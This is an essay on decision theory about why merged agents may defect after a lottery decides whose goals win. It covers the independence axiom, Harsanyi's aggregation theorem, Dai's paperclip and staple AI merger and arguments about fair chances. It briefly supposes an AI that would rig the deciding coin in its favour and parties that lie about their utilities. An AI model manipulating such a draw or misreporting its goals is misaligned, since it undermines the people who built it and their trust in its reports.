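# Why merged agents defect after a lottery decides whose values win

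## Merging two agents and drawing lots between their goals

A merged agent is a single decision-maker that two or more parties form by pooling their power and agreeing on how it will choose. The parties might be people, firms, states or AI systems. If their goals conflict and they can't compromise, they can draw lots to decide whose goals the merged agent will pursue, and each may expect to do better that way than by fighting. After the draw, the losing party has reason to break the agreement, and a merged agent that cares about giving each party a fair chance seems to have reason to draw again.

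Dai (2008) made an early proposal that AI systems might merge in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list. Dai started from two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of this but take on agency costs, the costs of getting the people who run the new firm to serve its owners. Dai thought that two AIs could avoid agency costs too, by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of what the two of them want, checking during construction that it will do so, and then giving it all their information and physical assets. They would need to check only once, whereas a corporation has to monitor its managers for as long as it exists. Two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai applied the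 scheme to one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples, and found that it can fail.

### One valley and two plans for it

Suppose Ruth and Karl both claim a narrow valley. Ruth wants to dam the river and turn the valley into a reservoir, while Karl wants to keep the old forest on the valley floor. They cannot compromise, because Ruth has no use for half a dam and Karl has no use for a half-drowned forest. If they fought over the valley, each would have a 40% chance of winning, and there would be a 20% chance that the fighting wrecked it for both. Alternatively, they could pool their money, crews and legal claims under one joint agent and toss a coin to decide whether it builds the dam or protects the forest.

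In decision theory, a lottery is a set of outcomes, each with a probability. The coin toss is a lottery with two outcomes at 50% each, and the fight is a lottery with three outcomes at 40%, 40% and 20%. The draw is the event that picks one of the outcomes.

Ruth needs more than a ranking to choose between these lotteries. She likes the dam best, the standing forest less and the wrecked valley least, but that order doesn't show how much worse she finds the forest than the dam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a way to measure this, which Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944. Ruth's best outcome gets the number 1 and her worst gets 0. The forest's number comes from the gamble between the dam and the wrecked valley that she finds exactly as good as having the forest for certain. If that gamble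 gives a one-in-five chance of the dam, the forest gets 0.2. These numbers are her utilities. Karl's preferences mirror hers, with 1 for the forest, 0.2 for the dam and 0 for the wrecked valley.

The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. For a lottery L whose outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

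EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

Ruth's expected utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48 from the fight and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 from the coin toss. An expected-utility maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, so if Ruth is one, she prefers the toss, and so does Karl.

| Option | Ruth's expected utility | Karl's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Dam for certain | 1 | 0.2 |
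| Forest for certain | 0.2 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fight | 0.48 | 0.48 |

An option is Pareto-optimal if no alternative makes one party better off without making another worse off. The fight fails because the toss is better for both. The other three options pass, as does every lottery between dam and forest, since any shift in the odds that helps Ruth hurts Karl. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out the fight but does not single out the fair coin.

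The wish to avoid a fight doesn't fix the odds of the draw either. Both parties do better than the 0.48 they expect from fighting as long as the dam's chance lies between 35% and 65%. If Ruth were stronger, with a 60% chance of winning the fight to Karl's 20%, fighting would be worth 0.64 to her and 0.32 to him. She would then turn down a fair coin, which is worth only 0.6 to her, but both would gain from any draw that gave the dam between a 55% and 85% chance. They would have to bargain over the exact odds within that range.

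#### Weights

Instead of tossing a coin, a merged agent can score each outcome by multiplying each party's utility by a weight, which sets how much that party counts, and adding the results. With a weight of 0.6 for Ruth and 0.4 for Karl, the dam scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 and the forest 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52, so the merged agent builds the dam. The merger in Dai's first message works this way. The coin toss also fits this description if it picks the weights, with heads giving Ruth a weight of 1 and Karl 0, and tails the reverse.

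One easily overlooked problem with weighting Ruth's and Karl's utilities is that their preferences don't fix the size of their units. Ruth would make exactly the same choices if all her utilities were multiplied by ten or increased by five, and so would Karl if his were. We therefore can't infer from their choices that one unit for Ruth equals one unit for Karl. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two people who rank three holidays identically and accept the same gambles over them, though one would be overjoyed with the top choice and the other considers it only the least bad.

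In the valley example, the dam and the forest both score 0.6 under equal weights. If Karl's utilities are multiplied by ten and the weights stay equal, the forest scores 5.1 and the dam 1.5, even though neither party's preferences have changed. A pair of weights is therefore meaningful only if the parties have also agreed on the scales.

#### Before and after the draw

Economists can judge a lottery ex ante, by each party's chances before the draw, or ex post, by what each party gets. Ex ante, the coin toss treats Ruth and Karl alike, giving each an expected value of 0.6. Ex post, one of them has 1 and the other has 0.2, the same as if the merged agent had picked the winner without a coin.

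Some agreements benefit both sides only ex ante, before the outcome is known. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay on deals that people or states might strike before AI transforms the economy, gives insurance as the classic case. A homeowner and an insurer can both improve their prospects by signing a policy before lightning strikes the house, but the insurer has nothing to gain from signing afterwards. Ruth and Karl are in the same position, because once the coin has landed, one of them would no longer agree to toss it.

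### The independence axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified ranking lotteries by expected utility with a theorem. If an agent's preferences over lotteries obey a few rules, then utilities can be assigned so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. One rule requires the agent to be able to compare any two lotteries, and another requires the comparisons not to run in circles. A third, continuity, requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rule made it possible to put a number on Ruth's view of the forest.

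The remaining rule is the independence axiom. It says that if an agent prefers A to B, then mixing each of them with the same chance of some third thing, C, must leave that preference unchanged. In symbols, with ≽ for "is at least as good as":

If A ≽ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every probability p.

Here pA + (1 − p)C stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. A, B and C may be plain outcomes or lotteries. Suppose Ruth prefers the dam to the forest, then learns that an earthquake has a 10% chance of wrecking the valley whatever anyone builds there. Under the axiom she must still prefer "dam, unless the earthquake comes" to "forest, unless the earthquake comes", because the two plans differ only if there is no earthquake.

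Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, introduce the idea with an everyday example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A businessman is considering buying property just before an election. He would want to buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and also if he knew that the Democrat would, so he should buy without waiting for the result.

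The axiom leads him to this conclusion in two steps. He first compares "buy no matter who wins" with "buy only if the Democrat wins". The two plans agree if the Democrat wins, so only the Republican case matters, and there he prefers to buy. He then compares "buy only if the Democrat wins" with "never buy". These agree if the Republican wins, and in the Democratic case he again prefers to buy. He therefore prefers buying no matter who wins to never buying.

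Von Neumann and Morgenstern left the axiom implicit in their mathematical setup, which, according to Fishburn and Wakker, caused a good deal of confusion until the economist Edmond Malinvaud cleared it up in 1952. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements in the same journal issue in 1950. Both wrote it as a rule about indifference: if an agent finds A and B equally good, it must also find the two mixtures equally good. Given the other rules, this is equivalent to the version above.

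The argument for the axiom is that the outcomes of a lottery exclude one another. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, because that person can wear both. But someone who holds a lottery between A and C will never have both, so on this argument C cannot make A any better or worse. The economist Paul Samuelson hesitated over the axiom until 1950, when he accepted it after "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'", but others have rejected it.

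### Three events that go by the name of defection

In this setting, to defect is to depart from the agreed result of the draw. The word covers three quite different events, which are easier to understand separately, assuming the draw has already taken place.

The coin lands heads, and the joint agent starts building the dam. Karl agreed to the toss because it was worth 0.6 to him, but he now faces a certain dam, worth only 0.2. If he has kept enough of his own crews to go back to fighting at the old odds, the fight is still worth 0.48 to him, as it was before the toss. He then has reason to resist, because the fight, although it is also a lottery and a costly one, is worth more to him than the dam.

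**The winning party stops paying.** Suppose the agreement also required whoever won the toss to pay the other a yearly sum. Ruth wins, builds her dam, and after a while sees no reason to keep sending Karl money. Karl has broken no part of the agreement and may have accepted the result without complaint. Forethought describes a similar case in which world events replace the coin toss. The United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and have an even chance of pulling decisively ahead, after which the leader would hold 10,000 units and the other 1. If both care about the order of magnitude of what they hold (the essay assumes logarithmic utility), the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would do far better by agreeing to take 5,000 each. But once one side becomes confident that it could take nearly everything, it has a strong reason to drop the agreement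 and keep the other side's 5,000.

**The merged agent wants to redo the draw.** Now suppose that Ruth and Karl have handed over everything they had and can no longer resist. Suppose also that they built the joint agent to care about fair chances, so that it prefers a coin toss to either a certain dam or a certain forest. The coin lands heads. The dam is now certain unless the agent tosses again, and it prefers a toss to a certain dam, so it wants to toss again even though nobody is pressing it to. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that argues for giving the axiom up, describes the general pattern. Before a coin toss, an agent considers the whole gamble and plans to take option B if heads comes up. Once heads comes up and the tails branch is gone, the agent compares A and B on their own, prefers A, and abandons its own plan.

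Karl's resistance and Ruth's refusal to pay are problems between parties, and the remedies change what each party can do or stands to gain. A court can order Ruth to pay, an escrow agent can hold her money from the start, and an inspector can check that Karl has disbanded his crews. All of these remedies depend on somebody outside the agreement, and sometimes there is nobody. Great powers, as Forethought points out, have no stronger body to appeal to. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical paper on how parties join and leave binding agreements, assumes for the same reason that a sovereign state can leave an agreement on its own. The paper adds that between software agents, several such assumptions become design choices. Dai had run into the same problem in 2008. Agents that cannot physically merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue one shared goal, with a trusted third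 party verifying the change, but when only two such groups are left, there is no third party.

The second toss is a problem inside a single decision-maker, so courts, escrow and inspections do not solve it. Ruth would certainly object, but she has given up the means to stop it. The parties have to build the remedy into the merged agent when they create it, either through what it values or through how far it treats a plan it has already made as settled.

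How much each problem matters depends on how completely the parties merge. Two states that sign a treaty keep their armies and create no joint mind, so they have to worry that one of them will resist or withhold what it promised, but have little reason to worry that a merged agent will change its mind. In a full merger of the kind Dai described, the original parties have nothing left to fight with or withhold, so the merged agent decides whether to honor the result of the draw.

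## Why a weighted sum of goals has no use for a fair lottery

In Dai's 2008 example, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if its own product takes up at least 60% of the universe within reach, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can reach that threshold, and an even split would leave both with 0. A war could also ruin them both, so they have something to gain from cooperating.

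Suppose the paperclip AI and the staple AI build a third AI that adds up their utilities with equal weights, and give it everything they own. It would have a 90% chance of reaching the threshold if it went for paperclips and an 80% chance if it went for staples. It can't do both, so it makes paperclips because they are likelier to succeed. The staple AI can work out before the merger that this would leave it with no chance, so it refuses to merge. Narrowing the gap would not help, since the merged agent would still put everything into paperclips if the chances were 80.1% and 80%.

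Tossing a fair coin between the two plans would give the paperclip AI a 45% chance of success and the staple AI a 40% chance. As with Ruth and Karl, the odds an AI will accept depend on how it would do in a fight, though Dai thought it should agree to merge only if its chance was close to 50%. If a fight gave each AI a 30% chance, both would do better with the coin.

To see whether different weights could make the merged agent choose the coin, let w be the weight of the paperclip AI and 1 − w the weight of the staple AI. The two plans score the same when 0.9w = 0.8(1 − w), which gives w = 8/17 and 1 − w = 9/17.

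| What the merged agent does | Paperclip AI's chance | Staple AI's chance | Score with weights ½ and ½ | Score with weights 8/17 and 9/17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes paperclips | 0.90 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.424 |
| Makes staples | 0 | 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.424 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0.424 |

With these weights, the merged agent is indifferent about whether to toss the coin. Even a small change in the chance of success with staples breaks the tie. If that chance turns out to be 81%, the agent makes staples for certain, and if it turns out to be 79%, it makes paperclips for certain. By contrast, moving the coin's odds from 50% to 51% changes each AI's prospects by less than one percentage point.

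### Why a lottery never beats its best outcome

The trouble is not special to these numbers. Take any lottery L, and let M be the highest utility among its outcomes. Then

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … ≤ p₁·M + p₂·M + … = M,

because the probabilities add up to 1. So the lottery can at most tie with its best outcome, and it ties only if every outcome that might happen has utility M. The outcomes can themselves be risky plans, such as trying for paperclips with a 90% chance of success.

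The independence axiom gives the same result without any numbers. Suppose an agent finds A at least as good as B, and mix each of them with the same chance of A:

pA + (1 − p)A ≽ pB + (1 − p)A.

The left side is just A, and the right side is a draw between B and A, so A is at least as good as the draw. If the agent likes B better, the same argument works with the letters swapped. An agent that strictly prefers the draw to both A and B therefore breaks the axiom.

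An expected-utility maximiser can still prefer a gamble to a sure thing. Someone whose utility is the square of the dollars they hold would rather have an even chance of $2 or nothing, with an expected utility of ½ × 4 = 2, than a certain $1, with a utility of 1. But the certain $1 isn't one of the gamble's outcomes, and the same person would rather have a certain $2, with a utility of 4, than the gamble.

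Dai concluded that two AIs that follow standard decision theory might refuse to merge into a third that also follows it, but agree to merge into one that doesn't. In Dai's other example, the obstacle is the AIs' differing beliefs. Dai suggested that the theory was made for individuals and may be the wrong standard for AIs that have to represent groups.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The AIs have little scope to avoid all this by combining their utilities in some way other than a weighted sum, because of a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Pivato and Tchouante (2024) describe the theorem in terms of a society and a planner who decides on its behalf, but it applies equally if the planner is a merged agent and the members of the society are its parties.

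The theorem assumes that the parties and the merged agent all maximise expected utility. It also assumes the ex ante Pareto principle, which says that if every party finds one lottery at least as good as another, the merged agent must too, and if at least one party also strictly prefers it, so must the merged agent. It follows that each party can be given a weight such that the merged agent always prefers the lottery with the higher weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities.

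*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that uses hardly any mathematics. An agent has to divide fruit between Ann and Bob. Both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's utility for a strawberry is s. The agent's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut scores w, and the reverse scores v. The proof solves for x, the score for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

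1. Start with an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob. Ann finds the apple exactly as good as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob gets a coconut either way. Since neither of them minds the switch, the Pareto principle requires the agent not to mind it either, and the gamble scores a·w. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob score s·v.
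2. Now compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. Its score is ½x. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Its score is ½(a·w + s·v).
3. In both tosses Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so neither of them prefers one toss to the other. By the Pareto principle the agent must be indifferent too. The scores are therefore equal, and x = a·w + s·v.

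Only the last step matters for fairness. In one toss Ann and Bob win or lose together, and in the other exactly one of them wins. The proof works only for an agent that does not care about this difference.

An agent that prefers Ann and Bob to share the same fate, even at a small cost to their chances, will sometimes overrule them both. Suppose it must choose between a lottery and a coin toss. The lottery has a 49% chance of giving both of them bananas and a 51% chance of giving both coconuts. The coin toss gives one of them a banana and the other a coconut. Ann and Bob each prefer the coin toss, which gives them a 50% chance of a banana, but the agent chooses the lottery.

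An online essay, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, uses this kind of argument against building a concern for equality into an AI that serves all of humanity. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) The argument applies whenever the agent strictly prefers one of two options and every party is indifferent between them. If someone then makes the other option very slightly better for everyone, every party prefers it, but the agent still turns it down.

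I think this is a good argument against an agent that cares about equal outcomes, but not against one that cares about fair chances. Take an agent that multiplies the paperclip AI's chance of success by the staple AI's and picks the plan with the highest product. The fair coin scores 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, while each of the two plans without a coin flip scores 0 because it leaves one AI with no chance. This agent never turns down a change that raises both chances, since that raises the product. It does violate the premise that the merged agent maximises expected utility, which the economist Peter Diamond disputed in 1967.

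#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Its 1955 version doesn't require them to be positive, because Harsanyi assumed only that the merged agent is indifferent whenever all the parties are. Treutlein, in an online discussion of bargaining, notes that stronger versions of the Pareto principle make every weight positive. But a positive weight doesn't guarantee a party any chance of getting what it wants. The staple AI had a weight of ½ in the first merger and still ended up with no chance.

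The premises also don't cover what a party could get by staying out. Treutlein points out that, depending on how the utilities are scaled, maximising their sum can leave a party worse off than if there had been no agreement. The staple AI is in this position if it has a 30% chance in a war and none in the merger. So the theorem describes what kind of expected-utility maximiser the two AIs could build without ever going against their unanimous wishes, but it doesn't give them a reason to build one.

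Two further limits of the theorem matter less here. The proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob, but no possible universe is 60% paperclips and 60% staples. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi did not state this assumption until 1992, but the original version of the theorem holds without it, though the weights may then not be unique. They also discuss Amartya Sen's objection that the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being. This objection matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the theorem to defend utilitarianism, as Harsanyi did, but it makes no difference to two AIs that only want to know which plan a merged agent will pick.

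### Corners, curves and flat stretches

A graph helps show when weights are enough. The horizontal axis is the paperclip AI's chance of success, and the vertical axis is the staple AI's. The paperclip plan is at 0.9 on the horizontal axis, and the staple plan is at 0.8 on the vertical axis. Lotteries between the two plans form the straight line joining them, with the fair coin at the midpoint. War, which gives each AI a 0.3 chance, lies well below the line. The line is the Pareto frontier, the set of all Pareto-optimal points.

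Choosing weights is like choosing the angle of a ruler laid across the drawing. All the points along the ruler's edge have the same weighted sum. To maximise the sum, the merged agent slides the ruler outward, without turning it, as far as it can while still touching a reachable point. At almost every angle, the last point it touches is one end of the line. The one exception is the angle for weights of 8/17 and 9/17, where the ruler lies flat against the whole line and every point on it ties. A tie-breaking rule, such as "if in doubt, make paperclips", only takes the merged agent back to one of the ends.

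Curved frontiers don't have this problem. Suppose two people share a cake, and each has a utility equal to the square root of their share, so each extra slice is worth less than the one before. The frontier then bulges outward, and the ruler touches it at a single point. Equal weights give each person half the cake, and a weight of 0.51 gives that person about 52% of it. They don't need a coin flip to decide who gets the whole cake, and both would refuse one, because half a cake is worth 0.71 to each of them and an even chance of the whole cake is worth only 0.5.

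*A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 online essay that restates a result by Stuart Armstrong, shows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' values, with no negative weights, as long as the parties can choose between policies at random. This includes the fair coin, since no plan scores higher when the weights are 8/17 and 9/17. But every other point on the line scores just as high, so the theorem doesn't give the merged agent a way to find the midpoint.

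A commenter on the essay added that a sensible way of reaching agreement may need different weights for different sets of options. For example, if the chance of success with staples is 60% instead of 80%, the rule that multiplies the two AIs' chances still picks a fair coin, but the weights at which the two plans tie change from 8/17 and 9/17 to 0.4 and 0.6. The parties therefore have to find the point they want before they can work out its weights, so a weighted-sum AI would only repeat a decision they had already made.

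A good answer to this is to choose the weights before the options are known. Suppose the two AIs must merge now, and they think it equally likely that making staples will have an 80% or a 60% chance of success. Making paperclips has a 90% chance in either case. If the merged agent tosses a fair coin whatever happens, the paperclip AI has a 45% chance of success and the staple AI has 35%. If it instead uses fixed weights of 0.45 for paperclips and 0.55 for staples, it makes staples when their chance is 80% and paperclips when it is 60%. The paperclip AI still has a 45% chance, but the staple AI now has 40%. Uncertainty about the circumstances replaces the coin toss, and the staple AI does better because the merged agent makes staples only when they are relatively easy to make.

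This works only because both AIs accept the same odds for the two cases and settle the weights before they learn which case they are in. *A fungibility theorem* acknowledges in an addendum that the right weights depend on beliefs, and that it isn't clear whether to use current beliefs or earlier ones. If the parties already know their options, as in the original example, there is no uncertainty to replace the coin.

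A flat frontier doesn't always require a lottery. According to *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, if two parties have enough of some resource that both value in proportion to its amount, usually money, the frontier becomes completely flat, and they can reach any point on it by one paying the other. A weighted-sum agent still couldn't help choose the payment, but the parties can write an amount into their contract. The paperclip and staple AIs have nothing to pay each other with, because each cares only about whether it reaches its threshold. They need a lottery because their frontier is flat and there is no actual outcome between its two ends.

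### Drawing first and building afterwards

One proposed repair lets the two AIs reach the midpoint without building an agent that prefers lotteries. They hand over their power, toss a coin they both trust, and only then build a new AI with only the winner's utility function. Before the toss, their chances are 45% and 40%, as with any fair coin. After it, the new AI is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a single goal. Biasing the coin would let them reach any other point on the line.

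In the comments on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, one commenter recalled proposing a procedure like this on a mailing list in January 2011. The order of the steps matters because if the AIs tossed the coin while they still held their power, the loser could refuse to hand it over.

Someone in the same discussion credited the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with a variant in which the AI's utility function depends on how the coin lands. Suppose the parties build this AI before the toss, and it gets a utility of 1 for reaching the paperclip threshold after heads or the staple threshold after tails. Its expected utility is 0.9 if the coin lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, so it would rig the coin to land heads if it could. To prevent this, the parties would have to keep the coin out of its reach or rescale its utilities so that it values both results equally.

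Another commenter accepted that holding the lottery first works technically, but found it unsatisfying because the parties settle on the lottery themselves and the AI they build doesn't embody what they jointly want. Together they prefer a coin toss between paperclips and staples to a guarantee of either, since one party or the other would veto each guaranteed outcome. No expected-utility maximiser can rank the three options that way. On this view, the parties' joint preferences violate independence, and holding the lottery first keeps that violation out of the AI's preferences.

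The objection depends on a definition of "joint preferences", and a further comment asked whether there is one. The paperclip AI prefers guaranteed paperclips to the coin toss, and the coin toss to guaranteed staples. The staple AI has the opposite ranking. Both rankings respect independence. The pair violates independence only if we treat it as one agent that prefers whatever both members would agree to. If they are two agents making a contract, neither has broken an axiom at any stage, and Dai's conclusion was too strong. Two AIs that follow standard decision theory can merge into a third that also follows it, provided that they let a coin toss decide whose values it will have.

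For a single decision, I don't see much wrong with this. It is less attractive if the merged agent will keep making decisions for a long time, because the loser's goal then has no weight in any of them.

### Ngo's argument and the Pareto objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, argued in 2025 that weighted averages are too inflexible for combining agents. In his example, Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much of it they get. An agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities gives all the cake to one of them, unless the weights balance exactly. In that case it doesn't care who gets the cake, and the slightest incentive can sway it. Alice and Bob might want the agent to value fairness between them, but an average of their two utilities can't include a third value. They could toss a coin for control, but the loser would have a strong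 incentive to back out. Ngo thought such mergers very risky because, in practice, the parties can never consider every possibility in advance.

One commenter objected that the parties should want a Pareto-optimal merger, because otherwise a different merger would be better for both. A Pareto-optimal merger produces an agent that maximises some weighted sum of their goals, after a coin toss if the chosen point lies on a flat stretch of the Pareto frontier. The commenter also expected that realistic agents would seldom need the coin toss, because they care about more than a single cake and so their frontier would be curved.

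A second reply was that Ngo had not taken Alice's preferences seriously enough. If cake is worth the same to her however much she has, she will happily go without in half of all cases to get slightly more than twice as much in the other half. An agent that gives the cake to whoever is easier to supply offers her this kind of deal. The paperclip and staple AIs got the same kind of deal from their fixed weights.

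Ngo agreed with the second reply, but said that the approach fails once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. He answered the Pareto objection with the example of a marriage. Spouses who each make some of the decisions will sometimes work against each other, and so fall short of the Pareto frontier. They could reach it by letting one of them decide everything while taking the other's wishes into account. But the other would be unwise to agree, because a spouse with complete control has little reason to keep considering those wishes. People therefore keep some power and accept the inefficiency, as countries do with democratic competition.

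Ngo also worried that parties might lie about their utilities. The usual way to learn someone's utilities is to ask, and a party can get a better deal by exaggerating how much it cares. Ngo therefore preferred procedures in which each party does best by being honest, such as having one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece.

Another commenter thought that AIs could get around the trust problem by building the new agent together, each checking that it runs the agreed code. This is close to the merger Dai first described. Ngo replied that building it together helps only if the code contains an explicit utility function, and that with an uninterpretable neural network the parties still have the same problem. The Pareto objection seems right to me about what two parties should aim for if they can check each other's goals and the agent they are building. Today's AI systems are neural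 networks, and two of them could not yet make those checks.

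## Fair chances and fair outcomes

Harsanyi's theorem limits a merged agent to a weighted sum only if that agent maximises expected utility. Diamond challenged this premise in 1967 with an example. A government has one indivisible good, and Ann and Bob would benefit from it equally and deserve it equally. It can give the good to Ann, give it to Bob, or toss a fair coin. Many people think the coin toss is better than giving the good to either of them outright, because it gives both a fair chance.

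Ranking options by the sum of utilities conflicts with that opinion. In *Randomization and Fairness*, Segal counts having the good as 1 and going without as 0. Giving the good to Ann then yields utilities of 1 and 0, giving it to Bob yields 0 and 1, and flipping a coin yields expected utilities of ½ and ½, so the sum is 1 in all three cases.

### The premise that Diamond denied

Diamond's example leaves most of Harsanyi's theorem alone, as going through its premises one at a time shows.

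1. *Ann and Bob each maximise expected utility.* Diamond can accept this. Each of them values the coin at ½, halfway between winning and losing.
2. *The government respects their unanimous preferences.* Diamond can accept this too. Ann would rather have the good outright than toss for it, and Bob would rather toss than see Ann get it. They disagree, so the Pareto principle doesn't settle whether the government should toss.
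3. *The government maximises expected utility.* This rules out a preference for the coin. As with the paperclip and staple plans, the independence axiom never lets a draw be better than both of its outcomes.

Anyone who prefers the coin has to reject the third premise, but only its independence axiom. Epstein and Segal (1992) replaced that axiom in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. They kept the Pareto principle and continuity and added two conditions about options that the government ranks equally. A lottery between two such options must be exactly as good with odds of one to two as with odds of two to one. And if at least one person prefers the first option and another prefers the second, a fair coin between them must be better than either. They proved that a government satisfies all these conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities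 that rises with each person's utility and favors a balance between them.

One such function for Ann and Bob is

W = ½(a² + b²) + 2ab,

where a and b are their expected utilities. Giving the good to either of them scores 0.5, a coin weighted two to one scores about 0.72, and a fair coin scores 0.75. The rule from the paperclip example that multiplied the two AIs' chances is quadratic as well. So for a single choice, at least, a preference for fair chances is perfectly coherent.

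### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi rejected all of this. He held that a chance matters only for what it leads to, and exactly one person gets the good whether or not a coin is tossed. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he argued that policy decisions must follow the rules of expected utility.

Harsanyi's second defence, which Epstein and Segal report from a 1975 article, was that even if random selection were valuable, accidents of birth and personal history would already have supplied it. He asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If genetic engineers could reshuffle everyone's genes at random, hardly anyone would think the new allocation morally better than the old one.

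Epstein and Segal agree with Harsanyi about the genetic lottery. Their rule favors tossing a coin only between equally good options, and the options may no longer be equally good if nature has already held a fair draw. They disagree with him about whether it was good to have a draw in the first place. Nature's lottery would be little comfort to the staple AI anyway. It knows before the merger that paperclips are easier to make, so it has already lost that lottery and wants one whose result is still open.

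The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives a different argument for Harsanyi's side in *Assessing risky social decisions* (2006). He imagines a device that picks the winner of a prize and carries a label with the winner's name. If the label reads "Ann", using the device is the same as giving Ann the prize. An impartial judge shouldn't mind if it reads "Bob" instead. Since the judge doesn't care which name is on the label, it shouldn't matter if the label is unreadable. A coin is like a device with an unreadable label, because the way it leaves the hand already determines how it will land.

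Fleurbaey admits that the coin would still look better if Ann had been chosen because she was the niece of the king's butler, and so adds that an earlier coin toss had picked her. This addition weakens the argument considerably, because it now compares one fair draw with another and only counts against tossing twice. Harsanyi needed the stronger claim that tossing once is no better than simply picking Ann.

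Real lotteries are poor evidence in this dispute, because they usually have advantages besides giving people a fair chance. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped to throw passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the crew should have drawn lots, partly because people with equal rights should be on an equal footing and partly because nothing else would guard against "partiality and oppression". Only the first reason is Diamond's. Harsanyi could accept the second, since a crew that picks the victims is likely to spare its friends, and drawing lots changes who dies.

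### Claims, and a chance as part payment

Neither Diamond's example nor the quadratic rule explains why an equal chance should matter when only one person can win. The philosopher John Broome offered an explanation. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he argued that utilitarianism does not adequately address when to choose at random, and in a later article he developed a theory of fairness based on claims.

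Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains a claim as a reason for a person to get some good that is also a duty owed to that person. A sick person has a claim to see a doctor, but someone who needs an onion for dinner usually has no claim to one, because nobody owes it to them. Claims create two separate requirements, that people satisfy them and that people satisfy them in proportion to their strength. For Broome, only the second is a matter of fairness, and it is purely comparative. If a doctor has one dose of a medicine and two equally sick patients, pouring the dose away would be perfectly fair. It would also be dreadful, because fairness isn't all that matters.

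When two patients have equal claims to a dose of medicine, holding a lottery is fairer than simply handing it to one of them, but less fair than pouring it away. Only one patient gets the medicine, but both get an equal chance of it, and a chance is a partial substitute for the good itself. If the medicine does enough good, the doctor should hold the lottery. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) argues that if the claims differ in strength, the lottery should be weighted so that a claim twice as strong as its rival gets a two-thirds chance.

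Piller thinks competitors will sometimes prefer waste to a lottery. Two rival states, for example, might rather see a prestigious project go to neither of them than toss a coin for it. Merging parties might feel the same way if each minds losing to the other more than anything else.

Under Broome's theory, fair odds can also differ from odds that keep the peace. When Ruth had a 60% chance of winning a fight over the valley and Karl had 20%, she would accept a lottery only if it gave the dam at least a 55% chance. Being good at fighting doesn't give her a claim to the valley. If her claim and Karl's are equally strong, the fair odds are 50%, and Ruth would reject them and fight.

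Diamond and Broome agree that the coin is fairer, but Broome doesn't think the independence axiom is at fault. Fleurbaey notes that Broome proposes counting the fairness of people's chances as part of their utilities, so that losing a fair draw is a better outcome than never having been in one.

### Three prospects

A lottery can give people equal chances and still guarantee unequal results. Fleurbaey shows this with three prospects for Ann and Bob. In the first, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 0 for certain. In the second, a fair coin decides which of them gets 1 and which gets 0. In the third, a fair coin decides whether both get 1 or both get 0.

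| Prospect | Sum of expected utilities | Smaller of the two expected utilities | Expected value of the smaller utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) for certain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin between (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

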